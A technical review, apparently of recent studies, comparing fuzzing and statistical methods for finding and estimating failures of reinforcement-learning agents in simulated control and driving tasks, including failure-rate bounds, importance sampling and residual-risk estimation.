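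The model also has to treat every possible outcome as equally important. Suppose the car's brakes fail in one step out of a million. In the worst case they fail every time, so a moving car that faces a wall is always exposed, and s₂ is no longer a bug. If the agent keeps its speed at s₂ and the brakes then work no better than before, it is sure to crash. Braking at once would avoid the wall in all but about five cases in a million. Jain and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between these two policies, so one unavoidable risk, however small, can hide any number of avoidable mistakes. The 2022 definition of Eniser and colleagues, which compares probabilities of failure, would count s₂ as a bug, but it requires the tester to estimate those probabilities.

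Faults are also harder to establish than bugs. The search can establish a bug by finding one safe policy, but for a fault it must also prove that no safe policy exists from one of the states that may follow, which can mean ruling out every alternative. When that proof takes too long, the tester knows that the agent could have avoided the violation but not which decision caused it.

Finally, a safe policy may never reach the goal. The search treats the goal only as a place where a run may end, so a car that stops and never moves again counts as an acceptable alternative. This is reasonable if safety comes before everything else, but it means that avoiding a fault may require giving up the task.

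### Feeding bugs back into training

Two studies from 2025 used bugs to improve training, although their bugs include poor performance as well as violations. As described earlier, Eniser and colleagues start some training runs from bugs that they find by relaxation. A bug that turns up in several rounds of testing has a higher chance of becoming a starting state. The share of runs that start from bugs is

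p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing all rewards by the highest. If four runs earn 100, 90, 100 and 80, the changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so Δ is about 0.13. With α = 0.5, about 43% of the next runs start from bugs. When rewards fluctuate more, the share falls, which gives the agent more practice from ordinary starts.

The results were mixed. At a simulated road junction, the agents in one range of rewards had more bugs than ordinarily trained ones. In a gridworld with few bugs, Eniser and colleagues had to lower α to 0.35 because higher values could reduce the reward from ordinary starts. They warn that an agent may overfit when it trains repeatedly on the same few bugs.

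In *On Picking Good Policies* (2025), Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues use tests to choose between agents rather than to train them. Training produces many versions of an agent, and the last one isn't always the best. They trained ASNets for 240 epochs in each of ten planning domains and selected one version using a score that combined the number of validation tasks it solved, the share of fuzzed states it solved, and the share of fuzzed states that were bugs.

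Most of the improvement in solved tasks came from using validation tasks to select agents. In Spanner, agents trained with the original stopping rule solved an average of 6 of 84 test tasks. Choosing the version that solved the most validation tasks raised this to about 82, while including bugs in the score raised it to only 73. Including bugs did help select agents with fewer of them. Compared with selection by validation tasks alone, it reduced the share of test states that were bugs in six domains, for example from 67% to 48% in Miconic, an elevator task, and from 30% to 21% in Transport. The share hardly changed in the other four. Most of these bugs were inefficient plans, so the result provides little evidence about violations.

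Eisenhut and colleagues also used the score during training to decide which version to train further. In Transport, when training could branch from any earlier version, this raised the number of solved tasks from 28.5 to 39.3 out of 55 after 40 epochs. After 240 epochs, random choice solved 40.8 tasks and choosing by score solved 40.3. Across the ten domains, the score seldom helped when training was long.

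Neither study trained agents on faults as Jain and colleagues define them. A fault identifies the decision that has to change, so a developer could retrain the agent on that decision or block the action while the agent is in use. Jain and colleagues suggest both as future work.

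## Six methods compared on the same agents

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared random testing and five fuzzers: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz, their name for the quality-diversity method based on MAP-Elites. They gave each method twelve hours per environment, ran every experiment five times, and used a second agent to check that each failure was avoidable.

| | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
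|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the fuzzer can change | 1 | 15 | 63 |
| Initial seeds | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| What counts as a failure | flag not reached in 200 steps | fall within 300 steps | collision, or destination not reached in 200 steps |
| Failure rate of the tested agent | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Failure rate of the second agent | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The failure rates come from random starts. Kang and colleagues chose agents that rarely fail, because almost any method finds failures in a weak agent.

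### What the second agent rules out

A failure counts only if the second agent completes the task from the same start. This excludes starts that no agent could solve. It also excludes solvable starts from which both agents fail, so a weakness they share never appears in the results. If neither driving agent can handle a van that cuts in late, the study treats that situation as if it were impossible.

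In CARLA the check can also wrongly attribute a failure to the tested agent. Other vehicles turn at random, so the second agent may succeed because it met easier traffic. Its success shows that the start was survivable, but not that the tested agent made a mistake.

The check probably removed few of the failures that random testing found. The CARLA agent failed from 7.2% of random starts in the preliminary test, and 6.6% of random tests in the main experiment produced a failure that passed the check. The check may remove more of the failures found by a fuzzer that seeks out difficult starts. Lin and colleagues took a similar precaution and published three agents that can solve the starts where their tested agents failed in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car.

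### What counts as a unique failure

Kang and colleagues count a failure as new if it has a new start or a new trajectory. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging the distance and reacting slowly. But when the starting condition is a continuous number, the rule counts nearly every failure as new.

The problem is clearest in Mountain Car. The fuzzers could change only the car's starting position, because the experiment kept its velocity fixed. Random testing's 5,731 unique failures are therefore points on a line, and many may be very close together. A tester could find where this agent fails with far fewer tests by trying evenly spaced positions.

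### Throughput and hit rate

The table gives the average number of unique failures. The brackets show the number of tests and the hit rate, both relative to random testing.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (0.71 × 1.44) | 11,945 (0.81 × 1.84) | 291 (0.80 × 2.30) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (0.72 × 1.32) | 7,330 (0.30 × 3.08) | 195 (0.92 × 1.36) |
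| G-Model | 1,210 (0.39 × 0.54) | 1,050 (0.23 × 0.58) | 188 (1.00 × 1.20) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (0.14 × 1.32) | 1,000 (0.20 × 0.63) | 140 (0.93 × 0.96) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (0.14 × 1.32) | 97 (0.02 × 0.73) | 77 (0.87 × 0.56) |

In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz ran 29% fewer tests than random testing but had a 44% higher hit rate, so it found 2% more failures. In CARLA, it ran 20% fewer tests at 2.3 times the hit rate and found 85% more failures. QDFuzz had the best hit rate in BipedalWalker, three times that of random testing, but ran so few tests that it found fewer failures. In Mountain Car, QDFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz had the same hit rate, so the fivefold gap in failures found between QDFuzz and the other two comes entirely from the number of tests.

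MDPFuzz lost about as much throughput in CARLA as in BipedalWalker, even though guidance should take up a smaller share of the testing time in a slower simulator. One likely reason is that measuring a seed's sensitivity requires an extra run, which also takes longer in CARLA. The number of tests also varied by a third between MDPFuzz's repetitions in CARLA, so one or two unusually slow runs may have lowered the average.

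MDPFuzz's lead is clear only in BipedalWalker. In CARLA, it led random testing by 134 failures, but the standard deviation of its failure count was about 160. In Mountain Car, the lead was 130 and the standard deviations were 105 and 155. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz significantly outperforms all the other methods on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. With only five pairs, the test's two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, so their ranking presumably pools the three environments and doesn't establish a lead in each one.

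### Fuzzers that stopped early

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively, and in the two simpler environments they ran out of seeds before their twelve hours ended, within four hours in Mountain Car and eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz must therefore have run at least 21,600 tests an hour in Mountain Car while it was active. That is at least 41% of random testing's rate, although CureFuzz ran only 14% as many tests in total. A tester could have given it new seeds and used the remaining time.

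In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every repetition, the same as the number of initial seeds. This suggests it dropped each seed after one failure. CureFuzz can't have worked the same way in CARLA, where it found 140 failures on average from 100 seeds.

Stopping early also distorts one of the study's efficiency measures, the area under the curve of failures over time. For random testing in Mountain Car, the area is about 35,300, close to what a steady rise to 5,731 failures over twelve hours would give (5,731 × 12 / 2 ≈ 34,400). CureFuzz's curve should have stayed at 1,045 failures for at least the last eight hours, which alone would add 8,360, but its reported area is 943. The calculation apparently ends when the fuzzer does, which lowers the area for fuzzers that finish early.

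Another measure, mutation generations per failure, is about 1 for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for G-Model in Mountain Car. It can't be the number of tests per failure, because MDPFuzz ran about 76 tests for each failure there. It may count the mutations between a failing start and its original seed.

### Did MDPFuzz use coverage guidance?

Kang and colleagues describe MDPFuzz as a fuzzer guided by Gaussian mixtures, but say they used its "updated version" because of the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb. This leaves unclear whether the guidance was still on, since the replication's software package can fuzz with or without the mixtures, according to its PyPI page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

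The test counts are more informative. In BipedalWalker, random testing took 0.097 seconds per test and MDPFuzz took 0.120, so MDPFuzz's guidance added about 0.023 seconds. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports an analysis time of 0.97 seconds per test for the coverage-guided version on the same task. At that speed, twelve hours would allow about 40,000 tests, but MDPFuzz completed 359,301. Hardware differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

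Kang and colleagues almost certainly ran MDPFuzz without coverage guidance. They also describe it as "lightweight" and "sensitivity-driven", which fits this reading. MDPFuzz's lead is therefore evidence for choosing seeds by sensitivity and keeping those that lower the reward, not for the density score that made the method distinctive.

In an extreme case reported by Lin and colleagues, the density calculation for that score took about 553 seconds per test on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than twelve days, so they switched the calculation off.

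### When low reward is a useful guide

Lin and colleagues compared the same methods, except SeqDivFuzz, by how many tests each needed to find its *first* failure. Their agents failed from between 0.06% and 0.23% of random starts. The averages over 20 repetitions were:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
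| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MDPFuzz was nearly five times slower than random testing in Cart Pole, where every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which starts are close to failure. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn little reward, and the fuzzer can end up searching near them. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests.

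That figure leaves out the 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz received as preparation. Including them brings the total close to random testing's 2,177. The Mountain Car agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, or about one per 2,000, so a tester might well find a failure before fuzzing began.

Prior Random Testing (PRT), Lin and colleagues' own method, spreads tests evenly over the possible starts but begins where the tester expects the task to be hardest. In Cart Pole, the tester expects this to be at the most extreme positions and speeds, and in Mountain Car, near the bottom of the valley with no speed. The Mountain Car failures were slightly to one side of that point, but PRT still needed far fewer tests than random testing. In Humanoid, its lead over CureFuzz and QDFuzz was not statistically significant.

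These results are compatible with MDPFuzz's success in Kang and colleagues' study, because a fuzzer that exploits known weak spots can be slow to find the first failure but then find many more nearby.

### Many failures, few kinds

Kang and colleagues measure variety by clustering similar failures, once by their starting conditions (input diversity) and once by their trajectories (output diversity). The method comes from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025). It compresses each failure into a few numbers, clusters the failures, and allows more clusters only if this improves their separation by at least 20%.

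| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA, but its output score was 2.0 in every repetition. Random testing found about half as many failures, but they fell into three times as many clusters. Fixing the flaw behind MDPFuzz's most common failure might eliminate most of its 291 failures.

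SeqDivFuzz scored 8 for input diversity in BipedalWalker, but Kang and colleagues call this output diversity in one passage. This error matters because they conclude that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse *behaviour*, although its output diversity score there was only 2. In their significance tests, SeqDivFuzz was also in the lower group for output diversity, while random testing, QDFuzz and G-Model were in the upper group. The six methods did not differ significantly in input diversity.

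The lowest possible score is 2, because the measure of separation needs at least two clusters, so a score of 2 may describe a single kind of failure. Of the study's 36 average scores, 20 are exactly 2.0. The method also counts separate clusters and doesn't measure how widely the failures are spread. Random testing draws starts from the whole input space, yet it has the lowest possible input score in all three environments, probably because evenly scattered points don't form clusters. Lin and colleagues measured how widely all the tests were spread, including those the agent passed, and random testing ranked second, after PRT.

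### Do different fuzzers find different failures?

The starting conditions that led to failure hardly overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions and recommend combining them, for example MDPFuzz with QDFuzz.

But two methods can explore the same region without choosing exactly the same start. In Mountain Car, the overlap was almost zero even though random testing tried more than 600,000 positions along one line. Any failure that another fuzzer found must therefore lie very close to a position random testing had tried.

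The same is true of BipedalWalker, where the agent fails on roughly 1.8% of the 1.07 billion possible terrains, or 19 million. If MDPFuzz and random testing had drawn their 11,945 and 8,026 failures independently from those 19 million, they would have shared only about five. Comparing two runs of the same fuzzer would be a useful control, and their overlap would probably also be close to zero.

Mazouni and Gotlieb compared the locations of failures instead of looking for exact matches. In BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, the failures from random testing and from MDPFuzz with and without coverage were mixed together. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers mostly found clusters of failures that random testing covered less. In ACAS Xu, each method seemed to find some failures of its own. These comparisons could be misleading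 because they rely on two-dimensional pictures of data with up to 406 dimensions, but they suggest that running several fuzzers is more useful in CARLA than in BipedalWalker.

Dividing the time between two methods would also reduce the total number of failures found. If failures accumulate steadily, six hours each of MDPFuzz and QDFuzz would find about 9,600 failures in BipedalWalker, 19% fewer than twelve hours of MDPFuzz. In CARLA, six hours each of MDPFuzz and G-Model would find about 240, compared with 291 for twelve hours of MDPFuzz. Finding fewer failures in CARLA may be worthwhile, because G-Model's fell into about ten behaviour clusters and MDPFuzz's into two. The clusters may overlap, so the variety of the combined set can't be calculated from the published scores.

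### Repairing the agent

Kang and colleagues also used the failures to retrain the BipedalWalker agent. They left out Mountain Car because it was too simple and CARLA because retraining would have taken more than a month. Each repair used 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 from normal training. Steps from failed runs had ten times the weight of normal ones, so they made up about 53% of the training samples.

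Each method then tested each repaired agent for another twelve hours. The percentages below show how the number of failures changed, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,000 random starts, on which the original agent failed 16 times.

| Failures used for repair | Same method | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | Failures in 1,000 starts (new ones) |
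|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −25% | −51% | 26 (20) |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | −59% | 13 (9) |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% | −42% | 19 (15) |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | +3% | 13 (11) |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | −58% | 17 (13) |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | −80% | 16 (14) |

QDFuzz has the largest improvement on its own test, 41.5%. However, the agent repaired with QDFuzz's failures did worse against random testing and MDPFuzz. Four of the other five repairs reduced QDFuzz's count by more than the QDFuzz repair did. The 41.5% is weak evidence of the value of QDFuzz's failures as training data, because QDFuzz's count fell sharply after almost any repair.

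Only the failures SeqDivFuzz found improved the agent against all six methods when used to repair it. The improvements ranged from 2.0% to 79.5%, although Kang and colleagues give the lower end as 17.5% in their text. The 2.0% was against CureFuzz, whose failure count stayed between 785 and 804 whichever repair it tested. Such a narrow range would be expected if CureFuzz's supply of seeds limits the count, and it makes CureFuzz a poor test of whether a repair worked.

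SeqDivFuzz produced the most consistent repair in this experiment with only 85 failures, compared with 8,952 from MDPFuzz. Every repair used the same number of training steps, so the extra failures could add variety but not more data.

The repaired agents also failed where they hadn't before. After being repaired using the failures MDPFuzz found, the agent failed on 13 of the 1,000 starts, including 9 it had previously handled. Kang and colleagues warn that repairs using failures from G-Model, CureFuzz and random testing can make the agent worse overall. On the 1,000 starts, G-Model's repair reduced failures from 16 to 13, while QDFuzz's increased them to 19, but such small differences may be chance. The twelve-hour random tests are probably a better guide, and in those the repairs based on G-Model, CureFuzz and QDFuzz all made the agent worse.

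The repair experiment is hard to reconcile with the main comparison. QDFuzz found 2,418 failures in twelve hours before repair, but 7,330 in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of only 3.4%. The other five methods also have lower counts in the repair experiment. The repair results are single figures without a spread, so another round of training might change how the methods rank.

### Recognising a failure before it happens

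In a further experiment, a neural network learned to recognise runs that were about to fail. Its input was 25 consecutive steps from a BipedalWalker run, either the last 25 before a failure or a random stretch of a successful run. When trained on failures found by one method and tested on those found by another, the network was between 93% and 100% accurate.

Since 30% of the examples were failures, a network that always predicted success would be 70% accurate. The network trained on random testing's failures was 93.17% accurate on CureFuzz's, but it still missed about 22% of the failures. Nearly all its errors were missed failures, because it raised a false alarm on only 0.24% of the safe examples.

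The last 25 steps may also include the beginning of the fall. A network can learn to recognise a robot that is already toppling without being able to warn in time to help. A more demanding test would end the 25 steps well before the failure.

### Testing a combination against its parts

Kang and colleagues included no method based on depth-first search. They excluded the 2022 framework of Tappler and colleagues under their rule against methods that lack public code or present serious obstacles to replication. The code for the 2024 follow-up is public, but adapting it would take some work. Mountain Car has no unsafe state from which the search could backtrack, and BipedalWalker and CARLA lack the finite set of actions the search needs.

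They also did not test their recommendation to combine fuzzers. Bartlett and colleagues come closer in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, which adds a second aim to Indago, the tool that searches for starts with a high predicted risk of failure. Their version, Indago-Nexus, also searches for starts that differ from those it has already chosen. It keeps a range of compromises between the two aims and selects one as the test. Choosing the *knee point*, where any further gain in one aim would require a large loss in the other, usually worked best.

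Indago-Nexus found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in driving and up to 40% more in parking, and it reduced the time to a failure by up to 67%. A directed search therefore seems able to find more varied failures without becoming slower. However, these are the best results from eight versions of the tool, and "distinct failures" means trajectory clusters. Indago, the baseline, only searches for likely failures, which is one half of the combination, so the experiment can't show how well the search for variety would do alone.

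PRT also combines the two aims by spreading its tests while favouring hard starts. Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing but not with a version that spreads its tests evenly and ignores difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tester's guess about difficulty. They leave combining PRT with other fuzzers to future work.

A fair test of combining two fuzzers compares the pair with two copies of one fuzzer, using the same total resources. *Rainfuzz*, a 2023 paper on ordinary software, made this comparison for a fuzzer that uses reinforcement learning to guide its mutations. Running it in parallel with AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, gave better results than running two copies of AFL++. The equivalent for agents would be to compare six hours each of MDPFuzz and QDFuzz with twelve hours of either one alone, clustering all the failures together so that each kind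 counts only once.

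## What a test campaign allows one to claim

The comparisons so far rank testing tools by the failures they find. A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know how often it will fail in use and whether it could fail in ways that no test has triggered, but a count of failures is not enough to determine either.

A violation found by a search proves that failure is possible, however contrived the search, as long as the test began from a situation that can occur in use. But the share of tests that fail under a search is not a failure rate, because the search selected the tests. Indago's genetic algorithm made a driving agent fail on 42 of 100 tracks, while the same agent failed on 1 in 100 random tracks. A stronger search would find more failures in the same agent.

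A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the search may have been stuck. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) contrasts fuzzing with formal verification, which proves that no error exists if it finishes without a counterexample. Fuzzing does not prove this, even if it runs for a year without finding an error.

### Clean random runs

Independent random runs support a numerical claim. If the agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

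p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one campaign in twenty would come out clean. A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

Lowering the bound on the failure probability to one in a million requires three million runs without a failure. At the speeds Kang and colleagues measured, those runs take about 58 hours in Mountain Car and 625 days in CARLA.

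The bound is also per run, so the length of a run matters. Three thousand clean runs of ten seconds add up to a little over eight hours of driving, and a failure rate of 0.1% per run would still mean a 30% chance of a crash in every hour. The bound also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If a tester finds a failure after 2,500 runs, retrains the agent and then sees 500 clean runs, the bound for the new agent is 0.6%.

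Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a driving agent always crashes in snow, and it snows on 1% of real journeys but in only one simulated run in 100,000. There is a 97% chance that 3,000 simulated runs include no snow. The tester would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for the simulator, but the agent crashes on at least 1% of real journeys. The random starts in the fuzzing studies have the same limitation, since they are spread over the permitted ranges and don't follow real traffic.

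*Statistical model checking* is a more formal version of this approach. As Mazouni and colleagues describe it, the tester simulates many runs of a model of the task, with the agent choosing the actions, and checks each run against a safety property. The result is an estimate with a statistical margin of error.

### Recovering a rate from directed tests

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because most runs don't fail. *Importance sampling* lets a tester make dangerous events more common and then correct for this in the estimate. Each run gets a weight w = p/q, where p is its probability in actual use and q is its probability under the *proposal*, the distribution from which the tester draws runs. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

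For example, a drone meets a strong gust on 1% of flights and crashes on 20% of those, so its failure rate is 0.2%. The tester puts a gust into half of 1,000 simulated flights, and about 100 of them end in a crash. The raw share of failures is 10%, but each flight with a gust has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. Plain random testing would need about 55,000 flights to reach the same precision.

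An agent faces a new disturbance at every step, so the weight of a whole run is a product:

w = d(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁) × … × d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T).

Here d(x|s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s in normal use, and q(x|s) is its probability under the proposal. The terms for the agent's choices and the physics cancel because they are the same in both cases. Over many steps, the product can become extremely large or small, much like the density score in MDPFuzz, and a few runs may then determine the estimate.

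Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce this problem by training a neural network to choose the proposal in each state. In one of their four test problems, a controller keeps a pendulum upright while random forces disturb it. The network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. Runs using the network included falls to both sides, whereas 200 ordinary random runs were all safe. Adaptive stress testing, by contrast, looks for the most likely failure and doesn't estimate the total probability of failure.

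The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many campaigns, only if the proposal can produce every failure that could happen in use. Suppose the drone also always crashes in fog, which occurs on another 1% of flights. The true failure rate is then 1.2%. If the proposal never includes fog, the estimate stays at 0.2% with the same margin of error, so the results give no sign that these crashes are missing.

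Giving fog a tiny probability satisfies the condition without helping much. If the proposal includes fog once in 100,000 flights, a foggy flight has a weight of 1,000. About 99% of campaigns of 1,000 flights will contain no fog and produce an estimated failure rate of about 0.2%. The other 1% will produce an estimate of about 100%. The average over all campaigns is correct, but a tester runs only one. Delecki and colleagues use a Gaussian proposal, which gives every disturbance some probability, so their method meets the condition but could still miss a remote kind of failure in practice.

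One precaution is to draw some of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of them come from it, no importance weight can exceed 10. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines several proposal distributions, because a single one may concentrate on one kind of failure.

Most of the fuzzers in the earlier comparisons don't allow this correction. In MDPFuzz, the probability of generating a given start depends on the seeds currently in the pool and how the fuzzer mutates them. Unless the tester can calculate that probability, q is unknown and the tester can't divide by it.

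### Failures of a kind not yet seen

After a campaign has found some failures, the tester may want to know how likely the next run is to reveal a new type. Böhme borrows an answer from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, is

U = f₁/n,

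where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. If 12 failure types appeared once each in 2,000 runs, U is 0.6%. The tester can expect to wait about 167 runs for the next new type.

This works because a run picked at random from the 2,000 is much like a new run that follows the other 1,999. The chance that the picked run is the only example of its failure type is 12 in 2,000, so a new run should show an unseen type about equally often.

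The estimate is a probability and doesn't give the number of missing types. Böhme uses *Chao1* as a lower bound on that number. It is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. If f₂ is 4, at least 18 types probably remain unseen. If 18 types shared the 0.6% probability, each would occur on average in about one run in 3,000.

The value of U depends on what counts as a type. If every failure with a slightly different start is a new type, nearly all types appear once, and U is close to the failure rate. Random testing in BipedalWalker found 8,026 "unique" failures in 444,764 tests, so U would be about 1.8%, however similar the failures were. If the tester instead sorts thousands of failures into two broad clusters, no type appears only once and U is zero.

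Böhme also applies the estimate to campaigns without any failure. The tester sorts all runs into types, for example by the path they took. Any failing input must then produce a type of run that no test has produced, so U is an estimated upper limit on the failure rate. For an agent, this is often less useful than the 3/n bound. If 12 types of run each occurred once among 2,000 clean runs, U is 0.6%, while 3/n is 0.15% and comes with a stated confidence level. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue a campaign that has already found failures.

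### Why an adaptive fuzzer breaks the estimate

The estimate assumes that the probability of each failure type stays the same throughout the campaign. A fuzzer that saves new seeds during the campaign is designed to change these probabilities. Suppose 10 of the 12 single failures came from the last 100 runs, after the fuzzer had saved a new seed. The estimate is still 12 out of 2,000, or 0.6%, although new types appeared in one out of ten of those last 100 runs.

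Böhme recognised the problem in 2018 but expected it to shrink as discoveries slowed down, and his experiments with the fuzzer AFL on six programs seemed to support this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. A tester might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

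With fixed sampling, the Good-Turing estimate can instead be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's 100th run enters a part of the code that no earlier run had reached. The number of code elements seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021/100 = 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100 = 0.03. The same correction would make sense for agents when a type is a cell of the state space, because one unfamiliar turn can take the agent through dozens of new cells.

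Estimation remains difficult for adaptive fuzzing even with this correction. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, one existing estimator was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program, and their own version was too high by a factor of more than 30 on average. An overestimate wastes time, while an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. These experiments all used ordinary programs, so the size of the errors for agents is unknown.

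An estimate of the remaining risk covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. The Mountain Car fuzzers changed only the car's starting position, so their results can't support a claim about other starting speeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests a suitably modest reading of the remaining risk as the chance that someone with a similar fuzzer and no more resources will find what the tester missed.

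### Testing the decisions that matter

All these methods sample from the environment. A tester who has a complete model of it can make much stronger claims. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses a Markov decision process with known probabilities to work out which of the agent's decisions could affect safety, and then looks up only those.

The method keeps two numbers for each state. The *optimistic estimate* is the probability of staying safe if every decision not yet looked up is the best possible one. The *pessimistic estimate* assumes the worst possible decisions instead. The agent's true probability of staying safe lies between the two. The method repeats these steps:

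1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the required level, and as failing if its optimistic estimate is below it.
3. Rank the states by how much the decision there matters.
4. Look up the agent's action in the highest-ranked states, and delete the other actions in those states from the model.

The rank of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions,

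rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [opt(s, a) − opt(s, a′)],

where opt(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a in s. The process ends when the two estimates are close together in every state or the testing budget runs out.

A two-square example shows how one lookup can settle several states. On square A, the walker can wait or go right to square B. On B, it can go right to the goal or down into a hole. Neither square is slippery, and the required safety level is 100%.

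| What the tester knows | Estimates for A | Estimates for B | Rank of A | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent goes right at B | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent goes down at B | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 | 0 |

A starts with rank 0 because a perfect player could still survive after either action. If the agent goes right at B, both squares are safe and the tester never needs to look up its choice at A. If it goes down, B is a failing state and the choice at A matters. In this way, the failing region grows outwards from the hole until it contains every state from which the agent is unsafe.

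The method resembles the boundary tests of Tappler, one of its authors, but isn't confined to one path. It also skips states where every action carries the same risk, even a high one, because no choice of action there could lower it.

### What the experiments found

The smallest safety experiment used a gridworld with lava, slippery tiles and 196 states. Pranger and colleagues needed to look up only 33 of the agent's decisions to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. The same method needed nearly all 196 when it chose lookups at random. Some of the 51 may be states from which no policy could guarantee safety, so they can't all be counted as the agent's mistakes. That agent had always started from the same place in training. A second agent, trained from random starts, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

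The second environment, in which a drone flies between buildings in wind, had 25,517 states and a required safety level of 95%. At the three lowest wind settings, the drone's policies met that level in every state where any policy could. At the fourth, the tested policy fell short in 15 states where a better policy would have met it, and at the strongest setting, the tested policy fell short in 775 such states.

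Random testing, by contrast, recorded about 613 failed tests in the fourth setting. If the starting states were evenly spread, no more than about 30 tests can have begun in those 15 states. In that case, most of the 613 failures must have begun in states where no policy could meet the 95% level, or in states where the tested policy met it but failed by chance. A tester who saw only the 613 failures would greatly overestimate how much a better policy could improve the results.

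Ranking also saved time, though proportionally less in stronger wind. It cut the method's running time from 1,793 to 269 seconds in the lightest wind and from 4,016 to 2,422 seconds in the strongest. However, looking up the agent's decisions took only about 0.02 of the 269 seconds. When lookups are this fast, querying the agent in all 25,517 states and analysing the resulting model once might be faster still, but the experiments don't include that comparison. Ranking should matter more when each decision is slow to obtain, for example because the tester has to run a physical machine.

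The third environment, the Atari game Skiing, has about 2.2 million states, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranked states into clusters and ran the agent from 20% of the states in each. If any run failed, they marked the whole cluster as failing; otherwise, they marked it as safe. With about 25 states per cluster, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters saved fewer tests, because one failure caused more safe states to be marked as failing, and the method then had to test around them.

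The guarantee no longer holds with clustering. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester tries five, there is an 80% chance of missing it. Even if five of the 25 are unsafe, the chance of missing them all is still 29%. When that happens, the model counts the whole cluster as a safe outcome, which can make other states look safe too.

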